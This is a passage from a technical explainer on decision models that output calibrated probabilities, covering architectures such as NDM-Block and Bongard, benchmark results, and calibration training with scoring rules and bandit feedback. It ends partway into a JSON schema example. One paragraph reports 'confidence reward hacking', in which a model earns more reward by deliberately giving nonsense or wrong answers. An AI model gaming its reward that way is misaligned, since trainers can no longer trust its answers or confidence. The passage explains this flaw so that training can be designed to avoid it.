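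The three inputs go through the same network, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with small trainable additions known as LoRA adapters. For each input, the network's final vector of 1,024 numbers goes to a head, which compresses it to 256 numbers and then to a single score. Writing $z_k$ for the score of candidate $k$ and $T$ for a constant that makes the distribution flatter or sharper, the probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

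In a run that Demir reports, the replacement got 97.1%.

Since each candidate has its own input, reordering the list can't affect any score. The drawback is that the network never sees two candidates together. Dividing one probability by another gives

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \exp\left(\frac{z_a - z_b}{T}\right)$$

which doesn't depend on any third candidate. If the replacement is ten times as likely as the receipt, it stays ten times as likely whatever else the programmer adds to the list. An option such as "none of these" also gets its score without regard to what "these" are, so it acts as a fixed bar that the other candidates have to clear.

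The main drawback is that the released version of BranchOne processes the message and the question again for each candidate, and it accepts up to 150 candidates. It encodes an attached image only once. On an A100, a data-center graphics processor, Demir's ten short questions, each with three candidates, took about 0.31 seconds per question.

### Arranging the request as a tree

*Narrow Decision Models*, from the Brazilian software company Softplan, presents NDM-Block, an architecture for organisations that want to train a small decision model for their own use. Its running example is a public legal office that must sort court communications. Like BranchOne, NDM-Block is unaffected by order, but it reads the document once and can compare options with one another.

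It first turns the request into a tree of text blocks. The state is the root. Each question is a child of the state, and each option or level is a child of its question. Yes/no questions have no children, and the question's own block contains the descriptions of yes and no. Every block begins with a marker, a special token that identifies the block's role.

The program then lays the blocks end to end in one sequence and runs an encoder over it. A mask controls which tokens attention can reach. A block's ancestors are its parent and its parent's parent. For a token $t$, let $V(t)$ be the set of all tokens in its own block and in that block's ancestors. The mask for $t$ and any other token $u$ is then

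$$M_{tu} = \begin{cases} 0 & u \in V(t) \\ -\infty & u \notin V(t) \end{cases}$$

In every layer, attention computes a raw relevance score $a_{tu}$ for each pair of tokens, adds the mask, and converts the result into a weight:

$$\alpha_{tu} = \frac{\exp(a_{tu} + M_{tu})}{\sum_v \exp(a_{tv} + M_{tv})}$$

A mask of 0 leaves the raw score unchanged. If the mask is $-\infty$, the exponential is 0, so no information passes from $u$ to $t$, and all the weight is divided among the tokens that $t$ can reach.

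A transformer also needs each token's position, because attention alone does not account for order. Ordinary models number the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on along the sequence. NDM-Block uses logical positions, which continue each block's numbering from the end of its parent, so options of the same question start at the same number.

The table uses an example ticket of 500 tokens with two questions, each cut down to two answers. "Which team?" has 20 tokens, "How frustrated?" has 15, and each answer has 10. A tick means the block in that row can attend to the block in that column.

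| Block | Logical positions | Ticket | Which team? | billing | technical | How frustrated? | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 0–499 | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Which team? | 500–519 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| billing | 520–529 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| technical | 520–529 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| How frustrated? | 500–514 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| Calm | 515–524 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Angry | 515–524 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |

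In the physical sequence, "technical" comes after "billing" and starts at token 530. But it has the same logical positions and the same row of ticks as it would if it were the only option of the only question.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at each marker: $h_S$ for the state, $h_Q$ for a question and $h_O$ for an option. It combines $h_S$ and $h_Q$ into a question vector, which also encodes the question's type. The option vectors of one question then pass through the set head, a small two-layer transformer with no position numbers. Options can influence one another only in this head. A scorer gives each option a number, and a softmax turns these numbers into a distribution over that question's options. A Score works the same way, with levels in place of options. For a yes/no question, the model computes one number from $h_Q$ and $h_S$ and maps it to the range from 0 to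 1.

The model also gives each option an adequacy score, which measures how well that option fits on its own. The model computes this score before the set head, so it doesn't depend on the other options. The surrounding code can abstain when no option's score reaches a given threshold.

The network is small. Its encoder, mmBERT-base, has 22 layers with 110 million parameters that training adjusts. It also has a table of 197 million parameters that turns tokens into their initial vectors, and this table stays fixed during training. The markers and heads add 6.4 million parameters.

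### Why order and other questions have no effect

*Narrow Decision Models* proves two properties of this design. Both follow from the fact that, after any number of layers, a token's vector depends only on the text of its own block and that block's ancestors, at their logical positions.

Before the first layer, this is true because each vector depends only on its own token. If it is true after one layer, it is also true after the next. The mask lets a token in "billing" draw on vectors from three blocks: "billing", "Which team?" and the ticket. By assumption, the vectors in "Which team?" depend only on that question and the ticket, and the vectors in the ticket depend only on the ticket. So the updated vector still depends on nothing outside those three blocks. The same step works for all 22 layers, including those that restrict attention to nearby tokens, because they measure distance by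 logical positions.

Suppose the programmer now swaps "billing" and "technical" in the list. The question, the ticket and the text of each option stay the same. So do the logical positions, because both options start at 520. The vector for "billing" is therefore unchanged. In the set head, attention sums contributions from the options, and the softmax divides by a sum. Neither sum depends on the order of its terms. If "billing" had a probability of 0.97 in first place, it still has 0.97 in second place.

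For the second property, suppose the programmer deletes "How frustrated?" from the request. Neither that question nor its levels are ancestors of the ticket, "Which team?" or the team options, so deleting them doesn't change any vector that contributes to the choice of team. The set head combines only options of the same question, so the answer about the team also stays the same.

The ticket's row in the table is essential because if the ticket could attend to the questions, information from "How frustrated?" could pass into the ticket's vectors and from there into the choice of team. The restriction may reduce accuracy, since the network has to encode the ticket without access to the questions. Ding and colleagues did the opposite in the final version of their model, Bongard, whose encoder reads the instructions of all the questions along with the state. They acknowledge that adding a question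 can then change the answer to another.

Shared positions make the order of options irrelevant even without the mask, because two blocks with the same position numbers can be swapped without affecting any sum. Isolating the questions requires the mask. *Narrow Decision Models* credits earlier work with sharing positions among the options of one question, and extends the idea to whole requests.

Neither proof says anything about whether an answer is right, or about rewording an option, which changes the text of its block.

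### Tests of NDM-Block

Computers round their numbers, so the two properties hold only approximately in a running model. Softplan's researchers measured the gap on a version trained with public data and fictitious organisation charts. Changes such as reordering options or removing questions moved the outputs by at most 0.000015 at ordinary precision. The researchers also ran the tests on versions they had deliberately broken, for example by removing the mask or using ordinary positions, and found differences of 2 to 14. This makes the result much more convincing, because it shows that the tests can detect a broken model.

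On 905 Choice questions, shuffling the options never changed the model's answer. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, changed its answer on 41% of them, although its accuracy was about 28% in both orders. It had not been trained for this task and was barely usable on it, so the 41% probably overstates how often better models would change their answers.

Comparing the options with the set head raised accuracy to 70.5%, from 65.5% when the researchers fitted a scorer to each option separately. It also raised the typical probability on the correct option (the geometric mean) from about 0.31 to 0.45. Accuracy fell as the lists of options grew longer. On Portuguese sentences from MASSIVE, a public dataset of requests labelled by what the speaker wants, it was 95.6% with 4 options and 74.0% with all 60.

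The researchers also compared NDM-Block with NDM-Pair, which encodes the state with one option at a time, as BranchOne does. Each was trained on 8 million tokens. NDM-Block ended with the lower average penalty on its probabilities, 0.819 against 1.024. But its training covered about 27,600 questions and NDM-Pair's only about 4,300, because NDM-Pair uses most of its tokens to repeat the state. The experiment therefore favors NDM-Block for a given amount of computation, but does not show which design learns more from the same examples.

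The researchers continued training the model on 32,000 real legal documents, which it had to sort into 28 types, such as appeals and judgments. In the paper's best-known result, the model chose the same type as the classifier Softplan already used in production for 91.2% of 9,092 documents held back from training. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the production classifier is itself a language model and no person checked its labels, so a new model that copied all its mistakes would score 100%.

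A much simpler method, which counts words and fits a weight to each, agreed with the production classifier on 90.2% of the same documents. NDM-Block's advantage was on rare types. On the eleven types with 50 or fewer test documents, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed documents and false alarms, was 0.75, compared with 0.37 for the simpler method.

The 28 types also covered only a small part of the incoming documents. The production classifier had labelled 87% of them "unknown", mostly certificates and notices, and the researchers left these out of training. When they later ran the model on 60,000 of these documents, the adequacy score marked 58% as outside the 28 types. The other 42% would have passed that check and received one of the 28 types, probably wrongly.

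### The cost of a ticket with four questions

The support ticket that Jevals recorded had four questions with 12 possible answers: a Choice with four teams, a Score with four levels and two yes/no questions. Assume that the ticket has 500 tokens, each question has 20 and each description of an answer has 10. The constructions then compare as follows.

| Construction | Forward passes | Input tokens to process |
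|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers as text | About 50, one after another | 700 |
| Next-token readout | 4, one per question | 2,200, or 700 if the ticket is stored and reused |
| Separate scoring, as in BranchOne | 12, one per answer | 6,360 |
| NDM-Block | 1 | 700 |

The figure of 50 is an estimate based on the reply Jevals got from Gemini 3.8 Flash. This Google language model added short explanations to its answers, and a shorter format needs fewer tokens. Tahir counts 11 passes for a small JSON answer to one question.

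The 50 passes that write text have to run in sequence, although each pass after the first handles only one new token. The 12 passes for separate scoring are independent, so a graphics processor can run them side by side. They take more computation in total but not necessarily more time.

A language model can also avoid most of the rereading. Its attention reaches only backwards, so the vectors for the ticket don't depend on the question that follows. A server can process the ticket once, store the intermediate results and then run only the questions through the network. This is called prefix caching. NDM-Block allows the same reuse across requests because its state attends only to itself. In Softplan's tests, encoding a state of 4,096 tokens took 59 milliseconds, and each additional question about it took about 5 milliseconds.

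Jevals measured 1.38 seconds for Gemini's reply and 0.45 seconds for Jev's four answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing text, because the two models run on different companies' hardware and their sizes are not public.

### Other open designs

Bongard divides the work between two networks. An encoder reads the state once, in both directions. A causal decoder then reads each question with its candidates and can attend to the encoded state. It handles up to eight questions at a time, so the four-question ticket takes one run of each network. With 7.5 billion parameters, Bongard is more than 20 times the size of NDM-Block. Ding and colleagues measured 221 milliseconds for 32 questions about one state.

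A causal decoder has the problem described earlier, that the first candidate comes before the others. Bongard corrects for this in its head. Let $h_i$ be the vector at the end of candidate $i$, and $g$ the vector at the end of the whole question, where the decoder has read every candidate. The score is

$$z_i = w^\top h_i + \frac{(W_c h_i)^\top (W_g\, g)}{\sqrt{256}}$$

where $w$, $W_c$ and $W_g$ hold trained parameters. The second term lets information about later candidates affect the score of an early one. It has to multiply $g$ with $h_i$. If the head simply added a number computed from $g$, it would add the same number to every score, and the softmax would cancel it. The formula doesn't make the order irrelevant, though, because the $h_i$ themselves still depend on it.

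Ding and colleagues defend the two-way encoder with an experiment on a smaller model. When they forced the encoder to read forwards only, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 64.6%. But they didn't retrain the encoder, which had been trained to read both ways, so some loss was expected. The experiment doesn't show that a network trained from the start to read forwards would do worse.

Laya, another open model, is an encoder that takes one question at a time and places the question and its options before the state. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, it cuts the state off at a fixed length, and its released versions give the options sequential positions, with the result that an option's position affects the answer. An optional layout gives the options shared positions and isolates them from each other, as NDM-Block does, but only within one question.

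Two designs in Ding and colleagues' survey differ more from the rest. CLM uses a frozen language model to turn the whole state into a single vector, and compares it with a vector for each possible action. A program can store these vectors and reuse them with little computation, but one vector has to hold everything about the ticket that might be relevant to any question. OpenJev uses a diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in blanks throughout a text at once. The state and all the questions go into one text with a blank for each answer, and the program reads the probabilities at the blanks. When the result is uncertain, the program reads them again with added noise.

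### What is known about Jev

TypeSafe AI has published very little about how Jev works. Almeida's announcement mentions "a new model architecture" and a "parallel sampler", and gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, but it doesn't describe the network. The parameters and training recipe are not public either.

Three days after the announcement, Hume (2026) published *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, an attempt to infer the design from 10,000 requests to the service. Hume concludes that Jev reads its probabilities from the internal vectors of a pretrained language model, processes the state once, keeps the questions separate and lets the options interact. Hume also infers that the network is causal and has "sparse capacity", which normally means that only some of the parameters are used for each token.

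These conclusions aren't equally secure. Ding and colleagues, who cite Hume's work, treat the separation of questions and the interaction of options as observed. Both are fairly easy to check from outside. To test separation, one can add or remove a question and see whether the other answers change. The test for interaction uses the ratio from BranchOne. If Jev scored its options separately, adding a third option would not change the ratio between the first two. If the ratio changes by more than the service's normal variation, the options must affect one another, which rules out BranchOne's construction.

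Ding and colleagues think response times suggest, but do not prove, that the system reads the state only once. A company with enough hardware could read the state separately for each question, using several machines at once, and customers would see much the same delay.

Jev's network type is even harder to establish, and Ding and colleagues list it as undisclosed. NDM-Block isolates questions, lets options interact and encodes the state once, but it uses a two-way encoder. Hume's inference that Jev is causal therefore needs evidence beyond those three features.

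Jev's performance also does not require an unusual design. *Releasing the Inner Jev* reports that open language models performed about as well as Jev when the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters and adjusted them with one fitted constant. TypeSafe AI may still have built something new, perhaps to make the model faster or cheaper to run, but Jev's accuracy alone is not evidence of that.

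## Training a model so that its probabilities match outcomes

Training has to calibrate the stated probabilities, because none of these constructions does. The right method depends on what the trainer can observe, which may be the right answer to every question, only the outcome of the action the company took, or only whether a whole program ended with the right result.

### When the trainer knows the right answer

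Suppose the company has 10,000 old tickets, and staff have marked each one as a refund request or not. For each ticket, training computes a penalty from the stated probability and the label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Two such rules are common. Let $q$ be the stated probability of yes, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, and the Brier score are then

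$$L_{\text{log}} = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q), \qquad L_{\text{Brier}} = (a - q)^2$$

Now take a group of tickets that look alike to the network, 70% of which really ask for a refund. If the network states $q$ for all of them, its average Brier score is

$$0.7\,(1-q)^2 + 0.3\,q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$$

If the correct answer is "yes" for 70% of these tickets, assigning each ticket a probability of 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, the lowest that any single probability can achieve. Assigning a probability of 1 gives an error of 0.30, even though "yes" is the best guess for each ticket.

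| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected reward, 1 if right and 0 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

The last column is for a different kind of training, in which the model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which rises until $q$ reaches 1, so this reward favors certainty however uncertain the tickets are. *LightDecision-1* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decision models that take images, uses the same 70/30 split to explain the choice to train on scoring rules instead.

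The two scoring rules have the same optimum but penalize mistakes differently. The log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the right answer approaches zero, so it corrects confident errors strongly. The Brier score is bounded, which keeps a few mislabelled tickets from dominating the training. *Narrow Decision Models* adds the two together for this reason, as do Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) in *SanSi*, a decision model that runs its layers several times.

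For a Score, Softplan's researchers replace the Brier score with the ranked probability score, which accounts for how far the predicted levels are from the correct one. It compares the predicted and actual cumulative probabilities, meaning the total probability at or below each level. Suppose a customer is "Frustrated", and the model puts 0.7 on that level and 0.3 on "Mildly annoyed", one step below. The cumulative probability is off by 0.3 at one level, so the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. If the 0.3 is on "Calm" instead, two steps below, the cumulative probability is off by 0.3 at two levels and the penalty doubles to 0.18. The Brier score would be the same in both cases.

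The label can also be a distribution. If seven of ten annotators call a customer "Angry", the trainer can use 0.7 as the target. Shen and colleagues point out that a 1-to-2 vote and a 10-to-20 vote give the same target, although thirty votes are much better evidence than three.

Training with a scoring rule favours probabilities that match outcomes in the training data, but they may not match outcomes in new data. A large network can memorise its training labels and then minimise the penalty by giving each one a probability of 0.99. After training, developers therefore often use temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on data held back from training. In Softplan's tests, this lowered the average confidence on Choice questions from 0.865 to 0.698, close to the accuracy of 0.678. It also lowered the expected calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033. This error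 is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. But the same constant made the log loss worse on public datasets, so developers need to refit it for each kind of data.

### Language models that state their confidence

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers is harder to train with a scoring rule alone, because its answer depends on text it has sampled, and sampling isn't differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model writes several replies to the same question, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found that training with this reward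 leaves models extremely overconfident on decision tasks, and that supervised training calibrates them better.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$, and earns

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would often have good reason to be unsure.

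| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The middle row is what one would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. Such a model would be wrong on 37% of the questions, so its calibration error would be 0.37. Its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, which is also what Damani and colleagues measured. Adding the Brier score fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On datasets unlike the training data it stayed at 0.21, which is large for a program that sets a threshold.

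The log loss would not work in this reward, although it is a proper scoring rule, because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. Suppose the model has an even chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries and states a confidence of 0.5, its average reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a log loss of 0.69, or −0.19. If it deliberately writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. Nonsense gets the higher reward whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 65%. With the Brier score, a model that has a chance $p$ of success and states $p$ as its confidence gets an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is higher than the reward for nonsense whenever $p$ is above 0.

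Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this trick confidence reward hacking and report that it occurs on practical datasets. They also show that the Brier term is safe only if it counts for no more than the correctness term. Above that weight, a model can again get a higher reward by giving wrong answers on purpose. A decision model trained on the full distribution doesn't have this problem, because its answer is always the option with the highest probability, so it can't choose an answer separately from its confidence.

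### When the trainer sees only how one action turned out

Suppose the program sends a ticket to the billing team, and billing can't solve it. The company learns that billing was wrong, but not whether technical or sales would have been right. This is called bandit feedback, and Microsoft's Decision Service got the same kind of feedback on the news stories it chose.

Training can still aim at honest probabilities. Let $p_a$ be the model's probability for option $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program picks an option at random according to the model's probabilities, observes $c_a$ for that option only, and gives the reward $c_a - p_a$. A policy gradient, the standard method for learning from such rewards, multiplies the reward by $\nabla \log p_a$, the change in the parameters that makes option $a$ more likely. Averaged over the options the program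 might have picked, the step is

$$\sum_a p_a \times (c_a - p_a) \times \frac{\nabla p_a}{p_a} = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a$$

The first factor is the chance of picking option $a$, the second is the reward, and the third is $\nabla \log p_a$ written out. Training holds the reward fixed when it computes the step. Let $B = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$ be the Brier score over all the options. By the chain rule, its gradient is −2 times the sum on the right, so the average step equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla B$. This is gradient descent on half the Brier score, although the trainer never sees the full set of right and wrong options. *Narrow Decision Models* and Ding and colleagues both give this derivation.

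Subtracting $p_a$ stops the model from drifting toward certainty. Suppose billing is the right team for 70% of a group of tickets and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. When the program picks billing, the reward averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so training lowers the probability. At 0.7, the average reward is zero and the probability stops changing. Without the subtraction, the average reward would be 0.7 for billing and 0.3 for the other team, so training would keep raising billing's probability toward 1.

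Individual training steps are noisy because each depends on which option the program sampled. Ding and colleagues conclude that a trainer who knows the right answer should use the scoring rule directly, since sampling would add noise but no information. They also warn that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, a common step in training language models, again pushes the model towards certainty.

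Bandit data can also be used to estimate how a different policy would have performed, if the program records how likely it was to take each action. Suppose it sent each of 1,000 tickets to billing with probability 0.8 or to technical with probability 0.2, and that technical received 200 and solved 80. Each solved ticket counts as five, because it had a one-in-five chance of going to technical. The estimated success rate if every ticket had gone to technical is therefore 80 × 5 / 1,000, or 40%.

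The same weighting works for any new policy $\pi$, including one that chooses differently for different tickets. If $\mu$ is the old policy, $s_i$ the state of ticket $i$, $a_i$ the action the program took and $r_i$ the result, the estimated average result of the new policy is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

So a company can test a new threshold or model on last month's log before using it on customers. But $\mu$ must be the probability with which the program acted, which may differ from the number the model returned. A refund program that always goes ahead at 0.9 or above acts with probability 1 on a ticket that scores 0.93. The log then has no results for the alternative on such tickets, and reweighting can't supply them. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the program had sent tickets to technical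 with probability 0.01, each success there would count 100 times, and one chance success among the thousand tickets would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points.

### Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions

TypeSafe AI says it trains Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (RLCD), but has disclosed little beyond the name and the aim. Almeida describes the target as "answers with epistemically honest probabilities" and contrasts it with training on human preferences or verifiable correctness. According to AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk, Almeida said RLCD is not a form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but gave no algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, works out the gradients that a Brier-score objective would produce, but this is an inference about what RLCD might involve. Nobody outside the company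 can tell whether Jev learned from sampled actions, known answers or both.

Several open projects have written their own versions. The small model eve-rlcd uses the reward $c_a - p_a$. Laya, the open encoder, instead adds random noise to the option scores four times, grades each of the four distributions with proper scoring rules, and moves the scores towards the noise that did better than average. It also keeps the ordinary log loss.

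Deka (2026) tested whether Laya's recipe improves on the log loss alone in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*. Deka trained the same biomedical encoder three times with each of several objectives, on questions such as whether an abstract supports a claim. The log loss alone scored 70.2 and Laya's recipe scored 67.7, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a different output head, the scores were 68.3 and 65.3.

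Deka traced most of the gap to the division by a standard deviation, the step Ding and colleagues warn about. Laya's recipe reduces the noise as training goes on, which shrinks the differences between rewards, but the division enlarges them again. By the end of training, the noisy term was 14 to 15 times too large and overwhelmed the log loss. Removing the division and comparing each draw with the average of the other three raised the scores to 69.2 and 67.8. Laya's recipe was better calibrated before temperature scaling, but afterwards every objective had a calibration error between 0.036 and 0.044. Laya's recipe was also slightly more accurate on tasks absent from training, though Deka considers those results too noisy to rank the objectives.

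Shen and colleagues report the opposite result for their own version of RLCD. They first train LightDecision-1 with the log loss, and then with a mixture of the Brier score and the log loss. In the second stage they compute part of the gradient exactly and estimate the rest by sampling 16 options per question and checking whether each matches the answer. They compared ways of doing the second stage on a model with 4 billion parameters:

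| Second stage | Average progress in 34 video games | Accuracy on questions about infographics |
|---|---|---|
| More training with the log loss | 20.5% | 90.2% |
| Mixed scoring rule, computed exactly | 25.8% | 90.6% |
| Mixed scoring rule, partly sampled | 31.2% | 92.2% |

The difference between the last two rows is puzzling, because both methods follow the same gradient on average. Shen and colleagues suggest that sampling makes the model skip some of its updates on wrong labels, which reduces overfitting. They may be right, but they give one result per method and no spread over repeated runs, and the difference on infographics is only 4 questions out of 244. The table also reports success, not calibration. In another experiment, the predicted probabilities for questions with divided votes did improve as Shen and colleagues moved more of those questions from the log loss to RLCD.

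Other evidence is weaker. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of models trained with a version of Laya's reward added to the log loss. It includes no run without the reward at the two larger sizes, so the reward's effect at those sizes is unknown. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) extends the idea to models that can reason in text before answering. It rewards the reasoning for how much it improves the probabilities, minus a penalty for writing it. When the answers are known, Deka's comparison of objectives is more careful, and it gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to a plain scoring rule followed by temperature scaling.

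### Bongard: trying every action in a simulator

Some outcomes have no label in advance, such as whether a move in a game leads to a win. For these, Bongard's developers trained in simulators, where software can copy a situation and try every action. This avoided bandit feedback, in which only the chosen action's outcome is observed. Simulator training was the last of three stages, which together took about 85 hours on one graphics processor at a time.

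In the first stage, Ding and colleagues trained the model on 27 million judgments with proper scoring rules. Programs generated many of the examples along with their answers, including pairs in which one changed fact reverses the right answer. The second stage taught the model to give related inputs, such as a search query and the passage that answers it, related internal vectors. On 14,606 reworded versions of familiar questions, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 85.9%. The model had been particularly bad at questions turned into their logical opposite, and its accuracy on these rose from 44.8% to 71.1%. But it became more overconfident on outside data, where its calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.15.

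The third stage used 29 simulated environments, including board games, business simulations and computer screens. From a given situation, the software tries each legal action and either plays on many times or calculates the result exactly. For example, if a move leads to a win in 140 of 200 continuations, the target for "Does this move win?" is 0.7. The model then trains on these targets with the log loss. Ding and colleagues call this stage reinforcement learning. The model does choose actions to reach new situations, but training adjusts its parameters to reduce the log loss rather than to increase a reward.

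After this stage, the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 16,992 simulator questions rose from 50.6% to 64.8%, and its Brier score improved from 0.482 to 0.289. Results on tests outside the simulators also improved, with accuracy on one internal set of 199 hard decisions rising from 45.2% to 73.9%. It isn't clear how much of this came from learning from outcomes, because the same stage began with extra supervised questions and a change that lets the encoder read the questions along with the state.

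The finished model, Bongard, correctly answered 78.05% of the 23,900 questions in DecisionBench, a public benchmark, compared with 72.0% for Jev 1.13. Its calibration error was 0.063, compared with 0.128 for Jev. In a direct comparison on 24 other benchmarks, Bongard led Jev on six, was within three points on another nine, and trailed by more than three points on the remaining nine, including tests for toxic language and for hidden instructions in a text. Bongard gave a fair coin a 0.500 probability of landing heads, while Jev gave it 0.80.

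Part of Bongard's calibration comes from temperature scaling rather than the three stages. On external development data, scaling reduced the final model's calibration error from 0.141 to 0.030. The 0.030 figure probably understates the error, since such data also helped to set the temperatures. The DecisionBench figure is a better guide.

### When the trainer knows only the program's final result

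A trainer may know even less if the company's records show only that a case should have ended with a 40-dollar refund, and not how the model should have answered each question along the way. If the program's rules are simple enough to write as logic, the trainer can pass the error in the final result back through those rules to the model.

DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by letting neural networks supply the probabilities in a logic program. Its standard example is adding handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and their sum, such as a handwritten 1, a handwritten 2 and the number 3. Nobody labels the separate digits. A network reads each image and returns a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and one rule says that the result is the first digit plus the second. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for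 the network's probabilities for the two images,

$$P(\text{sum} = 3) = p_1(0)\,p_2(3) + p_1(1)\,p_2(2) + p_1(2)\,p_2(1) + p_1(3)\,p_2(0)$$

Training minimises the log loss of this number, $-\ln P(\text{sum} = 3)$. Suppose the network is fairly sure that the first image is a 1 and has little idea about the second:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
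| Second image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The probability of a total of 3 is then 0.01 + 0.21 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.25. A 1 followed by a 2 contributes 0.21 of that, or 84%. The gradient is the same as if someone had labelled the second image as a 2 with probability 0.84, so training raises the network's 0.3 for that digit. It lowers the 0.3 for the digit 7, which can't be part of a sum of 3. After many such pairs, the network can learn to read digits from the labels that the rule and the known totals produce.

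*Narrow Decision Models* uses a sum of the same form to work out how urgent a court document is from separate answers about it, but only after the model has been trained. Training with such a sum requires rules that software can turn into a formula and access to the network's parameters, which users of a hosted model such as Jev don't have. Where a program calls a database or another company's service, the trainer can instead use bandit feedback, by sampling an answer to each question, running the program and rewarding the answers if the result is right.

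### Reasoning shortcuts

A program can produce the right result from a model's wrong answers, a problem researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a support program alerts a manager if the customer wants a refund or threatens to cancel. If the training data shows only which tickets needed a manager, a model can swap the answers to the two questions and still get every alert right. The mistake does no harm until someone reuses the refund answer in a program that pays out money.

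The digit example shows how many shortcuts the data may allow. Let the training set contain only the digits 0 to 4, in four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. The other two leave three possibilities:

| Image shows | Correct reading | One shortcut | Another shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
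| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three columns give the correct 5 and 6, so they have the same training loss. The error shows up only on a new combination such as 3 + 4, where the correct reading gives 7 and the shortcuts give 5 and 3.

Ideally, the network would stay unsure when given such evidence, but the training discourages that. Suppose that, for the pair whose sum is 5, the network gives each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 2 and 0.5 of being a 3. Then $P(\text{sum} = 5)$ is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because the formula treats the two readings as independent and so assigns the other half to 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. If the network instead commits to reading one image as a 2 and the other as a 3, the probability rises to 1, even if it has them the wrong way round. A proper scoring rule on the final result can therefore make the network confidently wrong about the digits. Van Krieken and colleagues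 identified this effect of the independence assumption in 2024.

Most remedies add information. More varied examples may be enough. In this case, one pair of 2s with the sum 4 would rule out both shortcuts, since the same network reads both images. Labelling one image of a 2 would also rule them out, because the sums then determine the readings of 3 and 4. A second task with the same images can also help. If the trainer also knows the products of the pairs, 2 × 3 = 6 excludes the second shortcut and 2 × 4 = 8 excludes the first. Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed such remedies in 2023 and concluded that shortcuts remain hard to deal with, partly because a realistic program has far more symbols than this one and nobody can list all the alternatives.

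BEARS, a later method from the same group, tries to calibrate the network's uncertainty without removing the shortcuts. It trains several networks to get the final results right while disagreeing as much as possible about the symbols, then averages their probabilities. In the digit example, the networks would agree on 0 and 1, but their average for an image of a 2 would be spread over 2, 3 and 4. The trainer can then see which symbols the data doesn't determine and concentrate labelling on those.

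## How it differs from a language model that answers in a fixed format

A program can also get typed answers from an ordinary language model through constrained decoding, which forces the model to reply in a fixed format such as JSON. A language model used this way is a fairer comparison for a decision model than a chatbot that answers in prose.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

Suppose the support program needs to know which team should get a ticket and whether the customer wants a refund. The programmer describes the acceptable replies in a JSON schema:

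```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
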